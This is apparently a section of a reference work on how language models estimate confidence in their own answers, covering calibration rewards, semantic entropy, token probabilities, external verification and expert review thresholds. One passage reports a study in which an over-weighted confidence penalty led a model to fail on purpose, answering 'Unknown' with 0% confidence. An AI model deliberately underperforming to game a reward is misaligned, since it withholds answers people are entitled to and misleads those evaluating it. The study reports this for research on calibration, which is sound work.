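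## Methods that make self-assessment more useful

Experts cannot check every answer, so a useful self-assessment has to show which answers need checking. Some methods are meant to improve the model's own confidence estimates, through training, repeated answers or token probabilities. Others compare its answer with something outside the model, such as a document, a calculation or an expert's opinion.

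### Rewards for accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only right answers, so a model loses nothing by stating 95% confidence in a guess. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also scores the confidence. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives the reward

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its real chance.

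The researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text to draw on. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other tests, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Training | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
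|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Same kind of question | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and confidence | Same kind of question | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Right answers only | Six other tests | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and confidence | Six other tests | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated the expected calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by only about one point. On the other tests it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The model's ability to rank answers, measured by AUROC, carried over better in this experiment. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 elsewhere.

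Instructions alone helped much less. When the researchers told the model with ordinary training to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A badly designed reward can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed. Suppose a developer multiplies the confidence penalty by $k$. A model that tries its best and states its true chance $p$ can expect to earn

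$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, because its confidence is accurate. If $k$ is 2 and the model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt scores −0.12 on average, so the model does better by failing on purpose. With $k$ at 2, this is true whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. If $k$ is 1, an honest attempt always scores higher than a deliberate failure.

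The researchers trained the smaller model Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards on questions like those above. The table shows its accuracy:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the confidence penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the penalty, the model gave up on many of the harder questions, and some replies were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user may prefer that to a wrong answer, but the model also missed more than half of the hard questions it could have got right. The same reward barely affected accuracy on one collection of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, so a developer who tested on only one collection could miss the problem.

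This research is still developing. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, proposes a reward that also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers kept some topics out of the training.

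The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the held-out topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the original models wrote their confidence as text, while the trained versions produced it through an added component that reads the model's internal state. The trained versions could also no longer answer questions, so a developer would have to run one alongside the original model.

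The researchers then compared the predictions with a measure of consistency, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. For a question with $M$ options and probabilities $p_1$ to $p_M$, it is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln M}.$$

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong. But its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

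On medical topics outside the training data, one model's predictions of its chances of answering correctly had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions of this model, Qwen3.5-9B, were far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the predictions of models trained on arithmetic again followed consistency when the researchers tested them on medicine or general science.

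Yax and colleagues conclude that the training teaches a model how well it does on familiar questions and how to detect how strongly it favours one answer, but that only the second skill transfers widely. This fits the partial transfer that Anthropic found in 2022. It also means that a model trained on general medicine may still be confident in an error about a rare disease if it makes that error every time. The study covered only small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger models may learn more.

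### Asking several times and comparing meanings

Consistency can also be estimated without training, by asking a model the same question several times in fresh chats and measuring how well its answers agree. Comparing only the wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can express the same answer in many ways.

Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers with the same meaning. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, credit the method to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. If a share $P(C_j)$ of the answers falls into group $C_j$, the semantic entropy is

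$$H = -\sum_j P(C_j)\ln P(C_j).$$

Suppose ten answers about a drug include "twice a day" four times, "every twelve hours" three times, "two doses daily" once and "once a day" twice. Counted as four different answers, they have an entropy of 1.28. But the first three phrases mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives two groups, with shares of 80% and 20%, and a semantic entropy of 0.50.

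A benchmark from February 2026, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested a simpler version of this idea on long scientific answers. Twelve models produced 685,000 responses, ten to each prompt. The responses to the hardest science questions averaged about 2,400 tokens. The benchmark measured confidence in an answer as the share of the ten responses that reached the same conclusion, regardless of reasoning or wording.

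Of the four measures, only this agreement was well calibrated across models and tests. Stated confidence and P(True) were mostly high whether or not the answer was right. The fourth measure multiplied together the confidence of every token, which cannot work for long answers. Even if every token had a confidence of 99.9%, the product over 2,400 tokens would be only 9%.

The multiple-choice questions made agreement look somewhat better than it is. The models judged each of the four options separately, and "incorrect" is the right verdict for three of them, so even a weak model that consistently rejected options would usually be right. Agreement was also well calibrated on the calculation questions, which had no such advantage. The benchmark did not test semantic entropy itself, because splitting long answers into separate claims cost too much and could produce hundreds of trivial claims.

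Asking a question repeatedly cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as the repeatable wrong values in the materials tests. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions several times. It is always right on 70 of them and always gives the same wrong answer on 10. On the other 20, it is right half the time and otherwise gives a different wrong answer each time.

| Fresh chats | Questions with full agreement | Of these, right |
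|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% |
| 2 | 85 | 88% |
| 5 | 80.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 80.0 | 88% |

A second chat reveals most of the unstable answers, but more chats never reveal the 10 stable errors. Ten chats cost ten times as much as one. The method also needs a reliable way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is easy for a number but hard for a page of medical advice.

### Token probabilities in medicine

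Token probabilities need only one answer. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model chose a letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability of the letter it chose, then looked for the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns show accuracy on either side of the cut-off for token probability:

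| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above cut-off | Right below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

Token probability was better for every model. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, and about 72% of its answers were above the cut-off. The other 28% contained nearly 90% of its errors, so a doctor who reviewed only those answers would have found most of the errors.

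The probabilities were still too high to take literally. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 99% counted as doubtful. Finding a cut-off requires a large set of already marked answers, and the best cut-off differs between models. The researchers also chose each cut-off using the same answers they tested it on, so the results look slightly better than they would on new questions.

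Most users cannot apply this method, because ordinary chat windows do not show token probabilities. Seeing them requires developer access to the model, and some companies did not provide them even there, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini. The exam format also made the method easier to apply, because a single letter contained the whole answer. A patient's question usually gets several paragraphs, in which no single token stands for the diagnosis. The method is also less informative for reasoning models, which usually settle the answer before the final letter.

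### Evidence from outside the model

Outside information can change a model's self-assessment more than further reflection does. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, tested 20 models on 100 medical questions. They first estimated each model's ability $\theta$ and each question's difficulty $b$ from the pattern of right and wrong answers, assuming that the chance of a right answer is

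$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

Each model then stated the probability that its answer was wrong. In one version, it first received the average error probability for that question across all the models. In another, it reflected on its answer in structured steps. The researchers scored the stated probabilities by how far they differed from those the formula predicted, so lower scores were better.

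The difficulty information improved the score significantly, but reflection alone did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, where lower is better, improved from 4.13 to 1.59 with the information and worsened to 5.87 with reflection. GPT-5 started at 1.06 and changed little in either case. Neither method made the models' final answers significantly more accurate.

Part of the improvement is circular, because the hint and the target came from the same estimate of difficulty and a model could improve its score by repeating the hint. The result shows that models use such information, but it does not show that they recognise their own errors. Producing the hint also requires marked answers from many models to the same question, which do not exist for a new question.

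A document, calculation, simulation or formal proof can go further and turn a judgment into a test. For this, the result must be able to contradict the answer, and it must not depend on the model's opinion of that answer. Each tool tests only part of an answer:

| Tool | What goes in | Errors it can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved source | A claim and a document | Invented references, claims the document contradicts | A document that is wrong, outdated or about a different case |
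| Calculation | A formula and values | Mistakes in arithmetic | The wrong formula or values |
| Simulation | Equations and conditions | Results that conflict with the simulated behaviour | Equations or conditions that do not match the real case |
| Formal proof | A precise statement and its proof | Steps that do not follow | A statement that differs from the original question |

Running the wing calculation as computer code would only reproduce the 0.55, because the code would use the same formula, which is for a wing of infinite span. A simulation of the whole wing would give a result close to 0.41 and expose the error. But if the assistant simulated only a slice through the wing, it would make the same wrong assumption and get about 0.55 again. Simulation is therefore most useful when someone other than the assistant decides what to simulate, or when the assistant has to start from the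 full description of the wing.

The gains in earlier tests fit this pattern. A calculator barely improved the hypersonics answers because it could not correct a wrong choice of formula. Web search removed about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's citation failures on medical guidelines.

Formal proof is the strongest test. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results, so a confident tone has no effect. The checker cannot verify whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant, as the two badly worded conjectures in the geometry test showed. An expert still has to read the statement, but this takes far less time than checking the proof.

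### Sending doubtful answers to an expert

Someone who can pay an expert to check only some answers can use the model's confidence to choose which ones. In the example at the start of this reference, Model B got 70 of 100 questions right, giving 60 answers at 95% confidence and 40 at 40%. If an expert checks and corrects the 40 low-confidence answers, only the 3 errors among the other 60 remain, so 97 of the 100 final answers are right.

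Model A's stated confidence was 90% for every answer, so any threshold sends either all of its answers to the expert or none. In the test of business questions, an expert needed 50 minutes per answer. At that rate, 40 checks take about 33 hours and 100 take about 83.

The best threshold depends on costs. If a check costs $c$, an undetected error costs $E$, and the expert corrects every error, a check pays when

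$$(1-p)E > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{E}.$$

If a check costs €50 and an error costs €400, answers with less than 87.5% confidence should go to the expert. The expert would then check 40 of Model B's answers, leaving 3 errors among the rest, for a total cost of €3,200. Model A's stated confidence of 90% is above the threshold, so the expert would check none of its answers, and its 30 errors would cost €12,000. Ignoring that confidence and checking every answer would cost €5,000.

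Real models can be much harder to use in this way than Model B. In March 2026, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open models that graded students' answers in chemistry, electronics and general science. Each model decided whether an answer met a criterion and rated its confidence from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. They compared this rating with the agreement among five repeated grades and with the token probability of the verdict.

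| Measure of confidence | Average ECE | AUROC | Model runs per grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.57–0.64 | 1 |
| Agreement among five grades | 0.229 | 0.54–0.58 | 5 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.56–0.66 | 1 |

Stated confidence was the best calibrated, but it was only slightly better than chance at separating right grades from wrong ones. It was better calibrated largely because its numbers were lower. The five repeated grades agreed completely 89.5% of the time, so their average confidence was about 97%, but only about three-quarters of the grades were right. That gap accounts for almost all of the calibration error for repeated grading. Converting the ratings also helped by lowering stated confidence, since a 9 out of 10 became 0.89 and an 8 became 0.78.

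These results seem to conflict with the benchmark on long scientific answers, in which agreement was the best measure and stated confidence failed, but errors arise differently in the two tasks. A model working through a long physics problem can go wrong at a different step each time and so give different answers, but a grader that misunderstands a criterion will probably misunderstand it every time. Even if all the grades without full agreement were wrong, about one in six of the unanimous grades must have been wrong too.

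Model B could deliver 60% of its answers directly with an error rate of 5%. At the same error rate, the highest share among the graders was 19.5%, from Llama 3.3 70B on general science. The best-calibrated grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 11.5% on the same questions. A school that required a 5% error rate would still need teachers to mark at least four in five answers. The cut-off also has to be set using marked examples, because most ratings were high and a cut-off of 50% would have accepted nearly every answer.

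### What a non-expert can do

A person with one question and no expert to ask has fewer options. In a 2026 experiment, Liao and Sundar tested whether a verification tool would help. McVerry reports that 477 people, who believed they were trying out a new health assistant, each sent it a question from a list and got a wrong answer. One answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

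Some participants saw an icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no tool. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice checked the answer.

People who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, which could explain part of the difference. The assistant's answers were also deliberately wrong, so lower trust was always the better response. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the tool would help people keep trusting a correct answer. It does suggest that a general warning has little effect unless it leads people to look at some evidence.

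Without such a button, a user can ask for sources. This is worth doing if the user opens them and finds the passage that supports the claim, because in the citation tests real sources often did not support what the model had written. Sources work best for facts that a lay reader can recognise, such as the maximum dose on a drug's official leaflet. They help less with the wing, because any aerodynamics textbook contains the formula $2\pi\alpha$, and a non-expert would have to notice that it applies only to a wing of infinite span.

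A user can check an answer by asking the original question again in a new chat, without including the first answer. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the user needs further evidence before acting on either. The user learns much less if they agree. Another company's model gives a somewhat better second opinion, since models have been better at reviewing answers from other model families than from their own, but different models often make the same mistakes. The user can also paste in the first answer and ask for a confidence rating, which is less inflated if the user presents the answer as their own.

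A user can also ask what would change the answer. For a calculation, this means changing one of the given values and asking for the result again. If the aspect ratio of the wing doubles from 6 to 12, the formula for a real wing gives

$$C_L = \frac{0.548}{1 + 2/12} \approx 0.47$$

instead of 0.41. An assistant that uses the formula for infinite span gives 0.55 both times. The user does not need to know any aerodynamics to see that the aspect ratio had no effect and to ask why. Sometimes there is a good reason, because not every detail in a question matters. A wrong formula that includes the aspect ratio would also pass, so the check can raise a doubt but cannot confirm the answer. The case for it rests on this kind of reasoning, since Liao and Sundar tested only verification tools.

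In medicine, the same question can prompt the user to supply information that the assistant never had. A patient who asks what would change a recommended dose may learn that it depends on kidney function or on other medicines. The assistant's list may be incomplete, but the patient may know that one of these conditions applies and can tell the assistant. Supplying a missing fact is more promising than asking "are you sure?", because in the trivia experiments models rarely corrected an error until the user gave them the right answer. A patient who does not know their kidney function at least has a specific question to ask a pharmacist.
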